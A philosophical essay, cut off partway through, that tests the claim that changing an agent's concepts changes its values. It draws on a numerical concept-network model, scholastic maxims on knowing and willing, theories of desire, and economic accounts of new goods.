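# Whether a Change of Ontology Is a Change of Values

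## The claim that a new ontology means new values

An agent's ontology is the set of concepts and kinds of thing it uses to represent the world. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, an organisation, or perhaps a computer program. An ontology can change, as when a child learns about molecules, and people's values change over a lifetime too. Philosophers and decision theorists have asked how the two kinds of change relate, and in particular whether someone who adopts new concepts thereby comes to value different things.

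In a series of blog posts on how minds form concepts, Sarah Constantin (2015) wrote that, in general, "changing your ontology is changing your values". For example, she wrote that nobody can put civil rights first without thinking that civil rights exist, and that someone who learns there are planets besides the Earth might make space exploration a high priority, though they could not have wanted it before.

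Constantin makes the remark while discussing what makes an ontology good, which she says depends on what the agent wants to do. The Japanese word *ao* covers both blue and green, and English speakers of the seventeenth century called lavender blue; a finer set of colour words may only become useful once there are bright synthetic dyes to tell apart. The choice of concepts therefore depends on the agent's goals, but the agent can only frame those goals in the concepts it has. Constantin concludes that an agent has to build up its ontology in rounds, judging each addition by the concepts and goals it has at the time. If her remark about values is right, the standard for choosing concepts can shift a little with every choice.

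Testing this claim requires some definitions. A concept is a mental category that groups things by a shared feature and can be part of beliefs and wants. A want is any state of favouring an outcome, from a passing wish for tea to a settled aim. A value is a lasting want, or a standard, by which an agent ranks outcomes. It is final if the agent holds it for its own sake and instrumental if the agent holds it as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe that fluoride prevents cavities. If they stop believing this, they may well lose the preference, but they will care about their teeth as much as before, because they valued the toothpaste only instrumentally.

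A utility function assigns each possible state or outcome a number for how good the agent takes it to be. On an ordinal scale only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 describes a ranking as well as 1, 2, 300. On a cardinal scale the sizes of the gaps matter too, as they do with degrees of temperature. Constantin's model needs a cardinal scale because it is a sum, and sums of ordinal utilities are meaningless.

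### The network and the score

The model, which Constantin set out in the previous post, describes how an agent works out how much it likes a situation. Concepts are nodes in a layered network, with sense perceptions at the bottom. Some higher nodes generalise over lower ones, as "animal" does over dogs, snakes and fish. Others combine simpler nodes, such as "unicorn", which is a horse with a horn on its forehead.

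A situation activates some of these nodes, to different degrees. Standing a few yards from a lion activates "tan", "lion" and "danger". "Tan" comes more or less straight from the eyes, while "danger" takes some inference. Constantin allows any kind of link to activate a node, including logic, prediction and mere association, and writes f(N) for the list of the nodes' final activation levels.

Each node also has a value. Some value judgments, such as pleasure and pain, are direct experiences, and the agent has to construct the rest. Feeling ill is unpleasant without any theory, but preferring health to sickness requires the general concepts "healthy" and "sick", and valuing an aspirin requires predicting what it will do to a headache. V is the list of the values on all the nodes. The score of a situation is the inner product of V and the list of activations, which is the sum of each node's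 activation multiplied by its value.

f(N)·V = f₁V₁ + f₂V₂ + … + fₖVₖ

A swimmer can be unpleasantly cold and still glad to be in the pool, because the pool also activates the concept "exercise", which the swimmer thinks well of.

Constantin hedges the formula. She thinks human values have many dimensions (health, beauty, love, challenge), so a situation gets a list of scores, and an agent can reduce these to a single number only if it has settled which dimensions matter more. She also does not claim that her "utility functions" obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual consistency conditions under which one can infer cardinal utilities from an agent's choices between gambles. Much of the complexity is also inside f. A lion behind a fence is majestic, but the same lion on one's own side of the fence is terrifying, and no fixed pair of values for "lion" and "fence" can produce both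 reactions. Her solution is that the agent values survival and predicts which scene is more likely to kill it, but she leaves open how the prediction works. Most of the intelligence is therefore needed before the values are added up, which is the easy last step.

Constantin takes the underlying ideas from *Introduction to Objectivist Epistemology*, a 1960s monograph by the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand, and says that she added the quantitative interpretation herself. The layered network is recognisably Rand's. In a passage that the Ayn Rand Institute reproduces, Rand describes concepts as a hierarchy in which more complex abstractions derive from simpler ones, starting from things one can perceive. Constantin's name for the scoring process, "teleological measurement", also comes from Rand. But in the extract in the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Teleological Measurement*, Rand says that this kind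 of measurement uses ordinal numbers, not cardinal ones. It grades choices by how far they serve or frustrate a standard, much as someone on a fixed income weighs each purchase against everything else the money could buy. This ranks choices by importance but doesn't give quantities that one could multiply by 0.8 and add together, so the weighted sum is a substantive addition, and some of what follows depends on it.

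### A telescope and a road

To illustrate the model with made-up numbers, suppose a town can pay for a telescope or a road. It has two relevant concepts, knowledge (which it values at 3) and comfort (5). It then acquires a third, "other worlds", which it values at 4.

| Concept | Value | Activation by the telescope | Activation by the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Comfort | 5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
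| Other worlds (added later) | 4 | 0.6 | 0 |

With only the first two concepts, the telescope scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.9 and the road scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8, so the town builds the road. Once the town has the third concept, the telescope's score rises by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to 5.3. The road still scores 3.8, so the town now buys the telescope.

Whether the town's values changed depends on what "values" means. If they are the weights on the things the town already cared about, they haven't changed, since knowledge is still worth 3 and comfort is still worth 5. If they are the whole list V, they have changed, because the list has grown from two entries to three. If they are the town's ranking of what it could do, they have also changed, which is visible in what the town is building. All three are ordinary uses of the word. The definition above, on which values are wants or standards by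 which an agent ranks outcomes, doesn't settle the matter, because it could refer to the standards or to the ranking they produce.

The reversal is also less automatic than the example suggests. The road was ahead by 0.9, so the telescope wins only if the town values "other worlds" at more than 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. If the town had learned of other planets and valued them at 1, it would have had a new concept, a longer list and slightly different scores, but it would still have built the road. Even the scores would have stayed the same if it had valued them at 0.

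However, the old concepts alone could not have reversed the town's decision. That took a new concept, entered separately and with a value of its own. Suppose that activations run from 0 to 1, and that learning about planets had only made the town notice how much knowledge a telescope yields. The telescope could then score at most 1 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5, and the road would still win.

### Where the 4 came from

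So it matters where the 4 came from. If the town only applied its old values to a new object, it seems odd to say that it has acquired new values.

Constantin's model has a mechanism for getting values onto nodes, and it mostly runs on what is already there. She treats the value of each node as uncertain, with links that let evidence about one node bear on its neighbours. Someone who has enjoyed playing with a cat has some evidence about how much they like cats, which is also evidence about how much they like animals. The inference runs downward as well: people who like kittens are likelier to like puppies they have never met. A brand-new node would get a provisional value in the same way. As it happens 4 is the mean of 3 and 5, so an agent that guessed the worth of an unfamiliar thing by averaging over what it already valued would land on exactly this number. (Constantin's inference would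 be subtler, and would lean more on "knowledge" than on "comfort", presumably.)

But she also has values that come directly from experience. For example, someone in the town might borrow a small telescope, look at Saturn, and be delighted. That delight is new evidence about value, which reasoning from 3 and 5 could not have produced. If 4 is based on that delight, it has a better claim to be new.

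One could tell the two cases apart by asking what would happen to the 4 if the old values changed. If the town stopped caring about knowledge and its interest in other worlds faded too, the interest was derivative. If the interest survived, it had become a value in its own right, whatever first prompted it. The score doesn't distinguish the two cases, because each entry in V is only a number, and f(N)·V is the same whether that number was inherited from "knowledge" or learned by looking through a telescope.

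It can also be unclear what counts as an old value. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Normativity*, describes a similar model, in which the brain gives every thought a positive or negative "valence" that depends on the concepts the thought contains. Concepts acquire their valence through learning, partly from whatever they tend to lead to, and that valence can always be traced back to innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry. Byrnes distinguishes these drives from goals. A goal like getting out of debt consists of concepts that a person learned, while a drive is more like a small device, built by the genome, that produces a signal in certain circumstances. If he is right, the 4 on "other worlds" comes ultimately from something old, such as curiosity or a wish for admiration, but the goal of seeing other worlds is new, because the drive contained nothing about worlds. Whether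 that goal is a new value or an old one depends on whether drives are values. Byrnes offers this as a proposal about how the brain works, which he defends on anatomical and algorithmic grounds. Even as a proposal, it shows that a goal can derive from what was there before without having been valued before.

### Soup, generosity and virtue

So far the town has learned a new fact, that there are other planets. But in Constantin's model, scores can also change without any new fact.

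General concepts add their value on top of the value of their instances. Her example is bringing soup to a sick friend. If bringing soup is good, generosity is good, and virtue is good, the sum counts the goodness of this one act three times. Suppose each of the three concepts is worth 2, the errand fully activates all three, and a quiet evening at home scores 3. Someone who has only the concept of taking soup to a friend gives the errand a 2 and stays home. If they also have the concept "generosity", the errand scores 4 and they go. Adding "virtue" raises the score to 6. They have learned nothing about the friend, the soup, or what soup does for the sick, and have only gained a more general way to describe something they could already do.

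Constantin knows that the model does this and thinks it desirable, because people ordinarily think better of things that are good across a wide range of cases. A prudent action still looks like a good idea at many points in time, and a just action remains a good idea whoever does it and whoever it affects. She says that a lot of ethics is a search for this sort of invariance, and an agent conducts that search by moving to higher nodes in the network.

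This thought is attractive, but it seems to justify only some of the increases in score that the model produces. If someone checks whether an action would still be good with the people swapped round, and finds that it would, they have learned something about the action, and it is reasonable for the score to rise. But the sum rises as soon as the higher node exists and has a positive value, whether or not anyone has checked. It also rises with each such node, so a person with separate concepts of generosity, kindness, charity and benevolence will rate the soup higher than someone with only one of them will, even if the two care about the sick equally. Constantin might answer that a good ontology would not keep four nodes where one will do, since she lists simplicity among the things to optimise for when modelling the world. That would limit the effect but not remove it, because "soup for a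 friend", "generosity" and "virtue" are all concepts worth having.

Byrnes's model is also roughly linear, and it also counts general concepts alongside particular ones. The thought of a teddy bear on one's bed takes its valence from that bear, from teddy bears in general, from fuzzy things, and so on. But he describes the result as "some kind of weighted average", with weights that depend on what one is paying attention to. Adding a node affects an average differently from a sum. Three concepts worth 2 each average 2, the same as one of them alone, so the person with the soup stays at home throughout.

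With the same change, the town would not switch to the telescope. Byrnes doesn't give an exact formula, but the simplest reading is to divide each score by the total activation. The road then gets 3.8 ÷ 0.8 = 4.75. The telescope gets 2.9 ÷ 0.9, about 3.2, or 5.3 ÷ 1.5, about 3.5, with "other worlds" added, so the road wins either way. For the telescope to overtake it, "other worlds" would have to be worth a little over 7, more than anything the town valued before. The modest value of 4 therefore reversed the decision only because the model adds the concepts' contributions. An agent that put the same values on the same concepts but combined them by this other formula would have stuck to its plan.

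There are other reasons to be wary of the addition. The Stanford entry notes that building an overall ranking by weighting and summing separate aspects requires strong assumptions of independence, roughly that how much one aspect contributes doesn't depend on the others. "Generosity" and "virtue" aren't independent, because every case of generosity is a case of virtue. "Other worlds" and "knowledge" aren't independent either if the town cares about planets mainly for what it could learn from them, and then the sum counts the same attraction of the telescope twice. Byrnes raises a different problem. The thought of avoiding a traffic jam has to activate "traffic" somehow, and traffic is bad, yet the thought is pleasant. He suggests that one mostly imagines the clear road instead, or passes from anxiety to relief, but he says he is unsure of the details. Constantin's version can attribute such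 cases to f, as with the lion and the fence, but the more it attributes to f, the less the sum explains.

Taken at face value, the double counting strengthens her conclusion a good deal. In her model, a change of concepts alone, with no news about the world, can change what the agent does, so nobody can dismiss every such case as ordinary learning. But this support depends on the rule of addition. A critic who thinks the soup was exactly as good before anyone had a word for generosity will take the example as evidence against the rule, and will want an argument for the link between ontology and values that doesn't rely on it.

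Going back to Rand's ordinal scale would avoid the arithmetic. The town would rank comfort first and knowledge second, and the new value would go between them without changing their order. But the ranking alone wouldn't determine whether to build the road or the telescope, either before or after the change, so it can't show that the new concept made any difference to the decision.

### Three claims in one sentence

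Constantin makes three claims that need different amounts of support. Two are in her sentence about planets. Before learning of the planets, one *couldn't* have wanted to explore them, and afterwards one *might* make it a priority. The third is her general statement that changing one's ontology *is* changing one's values.

The dependence claim is that one cannot value a thing without a concept of it. This follows immediately in the model, because V has an entry only where there is a node. The claim concerns what an agent can value at a given time, and it would be true even of an agent whose concepts and values never changed. Her examples don't quite fit it, because they are about what one believes to exist or to be possible, and a person can have the concept of civil rights while denying that there are any.

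The change claim is that gaining or losing a concept can change what an agent values. This asks for more. Dependence says only that the town could not have cared about other worlds earlier, and it leaves open that the town will shrug when it hears of them. For the change claim there has to be at least one case in which a value arrives or departs with a concept, and in which it isn't simply an older value with a new object. Losing a concept should do as well as gaining one: take "comfort" away from the town at the start, and the telescope beats the road by 2.4 to 0.3. (Strictly speaking, someone could accept the change claim and reject dependence, if they thought that new concepts unsettle people's tastes in some roundabout way. Constantin gets to change by way of dependence.)

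The identity claim is that a change of ontology is itself a change of values, not merely a cause of one. A single counterexample would refute it, and the town that learns of other planets and values them at 0 seems to be one. The town has a new concept, but it scores and ranks the road and the telescope exactly as it did before. Constantin could reply that the town's value function has changed even if the entry for the new node is a zero, because she holds that values are functions on a particular agent's network and don't apply to a different network. This reply makes the identity claim true by definition, but the claim then no longer implies that the town will want, choose or regret anything differently. She may not have meant anything so strict, since "in general" can mean "as a rule". A rule with exceptions is not an identity, though, and supporting it would take evidence about how often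 new concepts bring new values with them.

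## What one must have in mind to want a thing

The dependence claim, that one cannot value a thing without a concept of it, is much older than Constantin's *What's a good ontology?* (2015). Medieval philosophers had a maxim for it, *nihil volitum nisi praecognitum*, "nothing is willed unless it is first known." In *Sensible and Rational Appetites*, the historian of philosophy Maurice De Wulf describes it as a law covering everything the scholastics called appetite, from hunger to the will. Thirteenth-century scholastics argued fiercely over whether the intellect or the will was the higher power, but both sides took the maxim for granted, as De Wulf notes in *Relations between Intellect and Will*.

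A related but stronger maxim holds that people desire things only under the appearance of the good (*nihil appetimus nisi sub ratione boni*, quoted in Lauria (2017), *The "Guise of the Ought-to-Be"*). Elizabeth Anscombe defended a modern version. As Bond (1981) summarises her view in *On Desiring the Desirable*, we can make sense of someone's wanting a thing only if we know what they find desirable about it.

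An example of Warren Quinn's shows how someone could accept one of the two maxims without the other. Lauria and Deonna (2017) retell it in *Introduction*, which opens a collection of essays on desire. Someone is disposed to switch on every radio they come across, though they don't enjoy it and see no good in it. Quinn's intuition was that this person doesn't want to turn on radios. A reader who thinks they do want to has given up the maxim about the good. But that reader can still hold that nothing is willed unless it is first known, since the person has to recognise a radio when they come across one. The dependence claim needs only this weaker maxim.

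### Augustine's puzzle

People want to learn things they don't yet know, which is a difficulty for the claim that one must know a thing to want it. In *On the Trinity*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine accepts that nobody can love what they are wholly ignorant of, and then asks what students love. If they already knew the subject, they would have no need to study it, but if they don't know it, they shouldn't be able to want it.

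His main example is a person who hears the word *temetum* and wants to know what it means. They aren't in love with the three syllables, because they have those already. They can't be in love with the meaning either, because they don't have it yet. Augustine's answer is that they know that *temetum* is a word, and they can see how good it is for people to understand one another. They love that, and they look for the meaning because of it. (*Temetum* turns out to be an old word for wine. On learning that nobody says it any more, the person may decide that it wasn't worth remembering.)

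Augustine treats other cases in the same way. People fall in love with a beauty they have only heard about because they have seen beautiful things before and know roughly what to expect. A man who can't read hears of a skill that lets someone send silent words, made by hand, to a person far away. He longs for it because he understands its result. In the following chapter, Augustine concludes that in such cases we love something known and seek something unknown on its account. Even people who want any new knowledge at all love knowing, which is familiar to them, and not the unknown things themselves.

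Some eight centuries later Thomas Aquinas gave the general argument in *Whether knowledge is a cause of love?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. The good causes love by being its object, but a good can only be the object of appetite if someone apprehends it, so love requires some apprehension of the thing loved, though not much. Aquinas considers the objection that people love some things, especially God, more than they know them. He replies that to know a thing perfectly, reason has to distinguish its parts, powers and properties, whereas love takes the thing as a whole. Some people love rhetoric while knowing only that it enables a man to persuade others. According to study notes on *Question 27* of his treatise on charity, he also says that love can begin where cognition stops. So the maxim allows someone to love a thing greatly while knowing little about it, and only rules out love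 with no knowledge at all.

### The argument from content

Augustine and Aquinas wrote about knowledge and apprehension, which are not quite the same as concepts. In terms of concepts, the argument goes like this:

1. A want is for something.
2. What it is for depends on how the agent represents it.
3. To represent a thing as that thing, the agent needs a concept of it.
4. **So:** an agent without a concept of a thing cannot want that thing.

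Premise 1 seems safe. Some restless moods aren't about anything in particular, but it would be odd to call them wants for something.

The usual support for premise 2 comes from cases like that of Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother, even though Jocasta was his mother. If wants were for people and things regardless of how one thinks of them, he would have wanted to marry his mother, which he would have denied.

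A case about milk raises some doubt about this premise. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, imagine Millie, who is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she leaves it there. They argue that if drinking milk of any kind would satisfy her, she would be disposed to do whatever she believes will get her some milk, and she isn't. So only certain kinds of milk would satisfy her, even though it is true that she wants to drink milk. What a person wants can therefore be narrower than what they say they want, and it might seem narrower than what they have in mind too.

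But the evidence in this case is that Millie leaves the milk alone, and she does so because she believes it is spoiled. Someone who had no idea that milk could spoil would have drunk it. They would have been disgusted, which is some reason to say they had wanted fresh milk all along. If so, a difference an agent has never thought of can still frustrate a want. But it would be strange to say that this person had wanted the milk *as fresh*, or had preferred fresh milk to spoiled, before they knew there were two kinds.

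The objections below mostly concern premise 3.

### Wants without concepts

Newborns want food but have no concept of nutrition. Rats want to get away from cats. Aristotle says in *Nicomachean Ethics* that children and the lower animals act voluntarily, and that irrational creatures have appetite and anger, though they don't make choices. If all these creatures have wants and none has concepts, premise 3 is false.

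The natural reply is that the baby wants milk, something warm and sweet that it can tell apart from other things, and not nutrition. Nutrition helps explain why babies have this want, since babies without the want would starve, but it needn't be part of what the baby wants. Constantin supposes that babies have a few simple perceptual concepts hard-coded into their brains, and such concepts would be enough for wanting milk. The scholastics made a similar allowance for animals. According to De Wulf, they thought that the will needs an abstract good to aim at, while the appetite of the senses needs only a concrete object that the senses present as good.

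This reply risks making changes of ontology very common and mostly trivial. A rat's way of telling cats from other animals plausibly qualifies as a concept in the sense defined earlier, but if that ability is enough, a person who learns to tell two red wines apart has also changed their ontology. A stricter definition could require, for example, that the agent can think about the thing in its absence and draw conclusions about it. Some creatures may well then have wants without concepts, and the dependence claim is true only of wants that involve concepts. I don't think much depends on which definition one picks, as long as one doesn't switch halfway through an argument.

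### Dispositions to act

Another way to resist premise 3 is to deny that wanting involves representing anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that it consists of dispositions to act. In the theory's simplest form, an organism's wanting an outcome is its being disposed to act so as to bring that outcome about. A plant that turns its leaves to the sun might then count as wanting something.

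The simplest form has few defenders, because it counts too many dispositions as wants. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but it doesn't follow that she wants to. Philosophers therefore often prefer a version that Michael Smith has defended, on which an organism that wants p must be disposed to do whatever it *believes* is likely to bring about p. This version again requires representation, since an organism can't have beliefs about what would bring about p without some way of representing p.

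The same is true of most of the rival theories. The right-hand column of this table gives what each one implies about representation.

| Theory | What it is to want p | Must the agent represent p? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple action-based | To be disposed to act so as to bring about p | No |
| Belief-involving action-based | To be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring about p | Yes |
| Function-based | To be in a state whose function is to bring about p | Not obviously |
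| Pleasure-based | To be disposed to enjoy its seeming that p | Yes |
| Good-based | To believe that p is good, or for p to appear good | Yes |
| Attention-based | For the thought of p to keep returning in a favourable light | Yes |
| Learning-based | To use representations of p to drive reward-based learning | Yes |
| Deontic (Lauria's own) | To represent p as what ought to be | Yes |

The function-based theory is the awkward one for the maxim. If the biological function of a baby's hunger is to get it nourishment, then perhaps the baby does want nourishment, without representing it as such. Aquinas faced an older form of this problem. His authorities told him that there is love in all things, even those with no knowledge, such as a heavy body that tends to fall. He answered that this natural love is caused by a kind of knowledge in the Creator. A modern defender of the maxim can't say the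 same about natural selection, because it has no knowledge.

They could point out instead that a baby will suck contentedly on a dummy, which provides no nourishment. The function theorist will answer that the baby's hunger has misfired, as mechanisms sometimes do, and there may be no neutral way to settle who is right. But the dependence claim is about values, and an agent with values ranks outcomes. It can't rank one outcome above another unless it can somehow tell them apart. So even someone who accepts that plants want light has no reason to say that plants value it.

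### Whatever cures this

Augustine's students suggest a different objection. A patient with an infection in 1900 wanted whatever would cure it. Penicillin would have cured it, though nobody had the concept until the late 1920s. Yet in a sense the patient wanted penicillin, since it was what they were hoping for.

Augustine's answer applies here too. The patient knew what a cure was and wanted one. They didn't want penicillin as penicillin, so they couldn't have asked for it by name, worried about being allergic to it, or preferred it to another drug that worked as well. The description "whatever cures this" let them want something they couldn't yet identify, just as "the meaning of *temetum*" does for the person who hears a strange word.

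Wants of this kind can rest on a mistaken picture of the thing wanted. Augustine says that someone who loves a thing by report pictures it using things they already know. If the real thing differs from the picture, they may not love it, and if they do, the love begins only when they meet it. If the two match, they can truly say that they loved it already. In the next chapter, he suggests that a mind that longs to know itself, but does not yet, may love an imagined picture of itself that could be far from the truth.

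The descriptions can also be very thin. People want "something better than this", or to see what is over the next hill, and some set out to acquire a value they don't yet grasp. So an agent can aim at things well outside its ontology if it has enough concepts to describe them indirectly, and a lack of concepts limits its wants less than the dependence claim first suggests.

### Fodor's objection

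Jerry Fodor instead denies that anyone strictly lacks the basic concepts, without disputing premise 3.

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that psychologists had only one account of how people learn a concept, in which they form a hypothesis and test it. Suppose an experimenter sorts cards into those that are "flurg" and those that aren't, and a subject has to work out the rule. The subject guesses that a card is flurg if it is green or square, tests this on more cards, and finds that it holds. But to make that guess, the subject must already have been able to think "green or square". They have learned what the word "flurg" stands for, but they haven't gained a new concept. People can build complex concepts out of simpler ones, but on this argument they can't learn the simplest ones. Those must be innate, and experience can only trigger them.

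Many psychologists and philosophers reject this. Susan Carey, for example, has argued that children build new concepts by first learning a set of words as placeholders, such as the sequence of number words, and then working out what they mean. But the dependence claim can hold even if Fodor was right, because nobody can use a concept to want something until experience has triggered it. If the concept of a planet had lain dormant in everybody since the Stone Age, a Stone Age hunter would still have been unable to want to visit one. "Having a concept" would then have to mean being able to use it, and "gaining a concept" would mean that experience had triggered it.

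The original claim must therefore be narrowed. An agent cannot want a thing *as that thing* unless it can in some way represent it as that thing. This is close to a truism, but it prevents the mistake of reading a later want back into an earlier mind, such as supposing that the patient of 1900 wanted penicillin in particular.

### Four conditions

Constantin's own examples, civil rights and planets, turn on what someone believes to exist or to be possible, and not clearly on a missing concept. At least four conditions are in play:

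- having a concept of the thing
- believing that the thing exists
- thinking that the outcome one wants is possible
- thinking that it is within reach, so that something one could do might bring it about.

Gaining or losing a concept is plainly a change of ontology. A change of mind about what is possible or within reach is an ordinary change of belief. A change of mind about what exists is a borderline case, because people also use "ontology" for the list of things someone believes exist.

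These conditions block different things depending on the kind of want. Aristotle distinguishes wishing from choosing. He says people can wish for the impossible, such as immortality, and for things their own efforts could never bring about, such as a certain athlete winning a contest. But they choose only what they think they could bring about themselves. He adds that wish is more about the end and choice more about the means. For example, we wish to be healthy, and we choose the acts that will make us healthy.

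### Unicorns

A child who knows that there are no unicorns still has the concept of one, and can wish very hard to ride one. But the child can't sensibly go looking for one, as a medieval hunter who believed in unicorns could have. So a person can wish for a thing they believe doesn't exist, but can't sensibly make plans that rely on its already existing.

Knowing that a thing doesn't exist doesn't block every plan involving it, however. The people who set out to build the first aeroplane knew that there were no aeroplanes. Similarly, someone who thought it feasible to breed a horned horse could make that their life's work precisely because there weren't any.

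Believing that a thing exists can even end the want for it. Lauria discusses the principle that a desire for something ends once a person believes it is already the case. If Sam is standing in front of Niagara Falls and says "I want to see Niagara Falls", his companion will be puzzled. He may want to go on seeing them, but that is a different desire. Likewise, a person who wants there to be unicorns would normally stop wanting this after learning that there were some. Philosophers dispute whether the principle holds for all desires, but it fits the unicorn case well enough.

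There is also a philosophical reason to doubt that unicorns are possible. Saul Kripke argued that no possible animal would count as a unicorn, because the legend describes only how unicorns look and doesn't settle what species they would be. A horned horse would merely look like one. If Kripke was right, the child manages to wish for something impossible.

### Immortality

An agent who thinks immortality is impossible still has the concept of it. On Aristotle's account, such an agent can wish for immortality but cannot choose it.

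Some theorists of desire would resist calling this a want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who desires that pi be a rational number, or that they had never been born. No action could bring about either, which is a problem for the view that desires are dispositions to act. Defenders of that view can reply that these attitudes are wishes and not desires, or that they do involve some disposition to act, though a reasonable person is unlikely to act on it. The first reply makes the dispute largely verbal, since wants in the broad sense used here include wishes.

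Choice depends on what the agent believes to be possible, whether or not the belief is true. According to the ancient Chinese histories, the First Emperor of Qin sent ships to sea to find a drug that would keep him from dying. No such drug existed, but he believed that one did, so he could form a plan to get it. A courtier who thought the search hopeless could have wished for the drug but could not have planned to get it.

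How strongly people want a thing also depends on whether they think they can get it. Augustine says that a person with no hope of attaining something loves it lukewarmly or not at all, however excellent they see it to be. For instance, almost everyone thinks it hopeless to learn every language, so people mostly study their own. This is plausible psychology, but it describes only a tendency, and by saying "lukewarmly" Augustine allows that the want can survive. Lauria thinks that something has gone wrong when the want doesn't survive. The fox in La Fontaine's fable stops wanting the grapes simply because he can't get them, which is a poor reason to stop.

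Constantin's model can represent the difference between a value that has faded and a value that one can't act on. Beliefs about what exists and what one can do change how much the agent expects an action to activate a concept, but they don't change the concept's value. For example, the town values "other worlds" at 4, and a successful voyage to the Moon would fully activate that concept. If the town gives the voyage one chance in a thousand of succeeding, "other worlds" adds 0.004 to the voyage's expected score. If the town is sure the voyage would fail, the concept adds nothing, though the town still values it at 4.

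A town that has never thought of other worlds would make exactly the same decisions as one that has, until somebody built a rocket. The town that had thought of them could then use a value it already had to plan for the voyage, while the other would first have to work out what a voyage to another world was and whether it cared.

### Planets

The planets are a more complicated case, because the word has changed meaning. "Planet" comes from the Greek for "wanderer", and ancient astronomers used it for the seven lights that move against the background of the fixed stars: the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. On the usual view the Earth was not a planet, since it stood still in the middle. In 1543 Copernicus published a book arguing that the Earth moves around the Sun like the other planets.

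People had watched Mars for thousands of years before they learned, in Constantin's sense, that there are other planets besides the Earth. Until then, most of them presumably didn't think of Mars as a place with ground one could stand on. A stargazer who took it for a wandering light could have wished to get closer to the light, but couldn't have wished to explore Mars as a world, because they lacked that concept of it.

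But that concept was available long before Copernicus to anyone with some imagination. In Lucian's *Verae historiae*, written in the second century, the narrator sails past the Pillars of Heracles to find out where the ocean ends and who lives on the other side. This is a want by description, and what he finds goes far beyond what he had in mind. A whirlwind carries his ship into the sky, and on the eighth day the crew land on the Moon, "a great earth in the air like an island", which is inhabited and cultivated. At night they see another earth below them, with cities, rivers, seas and forests, and judge it to be their own. The king of the Moon has been trying to send his poorest subjects to colonise the Morning-star, which is empty, but the king of the Sun stopped them, and the two kings are at war.

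Lucian built all this from familiar materials: earths, islands, colonies, jealous kings. He and his readers could therefore think of Venus as land to settle, some thirteen centuries before Copernicus, but they didn't believe in it. He warns readers that the things in his book do not and could not exist. He also says that every word of it is a lie, so we shouldn't take the warning as his considered astronomy, but he plainly expected people to understand the voyage without believing in it. A reader could finish the book wishing to see the Moon, but could hardly have begun planning a trip there.

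In 1640 the English clergyman John Wilkins argued, in a new edition of his book on the Moon as a world, that later generations might find a way to travel there. Wilkins had the concept of such a journey, believed the Moon was a world and thought the journey possible. He could hope for it and encourage others to work on flying, but he couldn't choose to go. Governments couldn't make such a journey a priority and spend money on it until the middle of the twentieth century.

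Constantin's sentence about planets therefore holds for priorities but not for wants in general. People can't sensibly prioritise a voyage they think impossible, but they could want one, in the sense of wishing for it, as soon as they could imagine it. Wishing is enough for a value, because people can rank outcomes they have no power over. Most of what changed between Lucian's readers and the first space programmes was what people believed and could build. To show that a new ontology brought a new value, one needs a case more like the stargazer's, in which the concept itself was missing, and then has to check that the new concept was not simply a new way to serve something the stargazer already cared about.

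## New wants, or old wants with new objects

Economists face this problem whenever somebody invents a product. Nobody in 1750 wanted to travel by steam train, but a century later many people did. The railway may have given them a new want, or it may have been a better way to satisfy wants their great-grandparents already had. If every apparently new want is an old one with a new object, then the change claim, that gaining a concept can change what an agent values, is hard to defend.

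### Goods as bundles of characteristics

Lancaster (1966), in *Change and Innovation in the Technology of Consumption*, proposed that consumers want the characteristics that goods provide, not the goods themselves. LibreTexts' *Lancasters (1966) Characteristics Model* gives the example of orange juice, which a shopper buys for its vitamin C, potassium and sweet, tart taste. In a companion paper, *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, Lancaster assumed that each good yields several characteristics in fixed proportions and that people's preferences are about these characteristics.

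A new good is then often a new mixture of familiar characteristics. Suppose a traveller cares only about speed and safety, and scores each vehicle as 3 × speed + 2 × safety, though Lancaster's approach doesn't require a simple sum like this. A horse has speed 2 and safety 4, so it scores 6 + 8 = 14. Then somebody invents the train, with speed 6 and safety 3, which scores 18 + 6 = 24. The traveller now wants to go by train, which they could not have wanted before, but they still give speed a weight of 3 and safety a weight of 2. They value the train only as a means to speed and safety, so if a vehicle with speed 7 and safety 4 came along, it would score 29 and they would abandon the train without regret.

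A strength of this account is that it can be tested. An observer could estimate the two weights from the traveller's choices among horses, carriages and boats, and use them to predict, before trains existed, how the traveller would value one.

But the prediction works only because the train offers more or less of what the traveller already scored. Suppose the next vehicle is a spacecraft, in which passengers float. Let *w* be the weight the traveller puts on floating.

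| Vehicle | Speed | Safety | Weightlessness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 2 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Train | 6 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| Spacecraft | 10 | 1 | 4 | 32 + 4*w* |

The traveller prefers the spacecraft to the train if *w* is above −2, and the train if it is below. We can't tell which from their earlier choices, because every earlier vehicle had a weightlessness of zero, so the value of *w* made no difference.

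Like the town's 4 for "other worlds", *w* could come from older values or from a new delight. It would come from older values if, for example, floating made the traveller sick. If it comes from delight, someone who believes in fixed tastes can say that the traveller had always liked weightlessness but never had a chance to show it, while someone else can say that the liking began on the first flight. All the traveller's choices before the flight fit both explanations.

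### Learning to like music

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker 1977) is the boldest defence of fixed tastes. Its title is the maxim that there is no disputing about tastes, which people usually take to mean that an argument has to stop once it comes down to a difference of taste. Stigler and Becker preferred to read it as saying that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. When behaviour changes, they thought, an economist should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes rather than conclude that tastes have changed.

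Music looks like a bad case for them. Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that listeners don't consume music directly. They produce something called music appreciation, M, out of their time, t, and their skill as listeners, S:

U = U(M, Z), where M = M(t, S)

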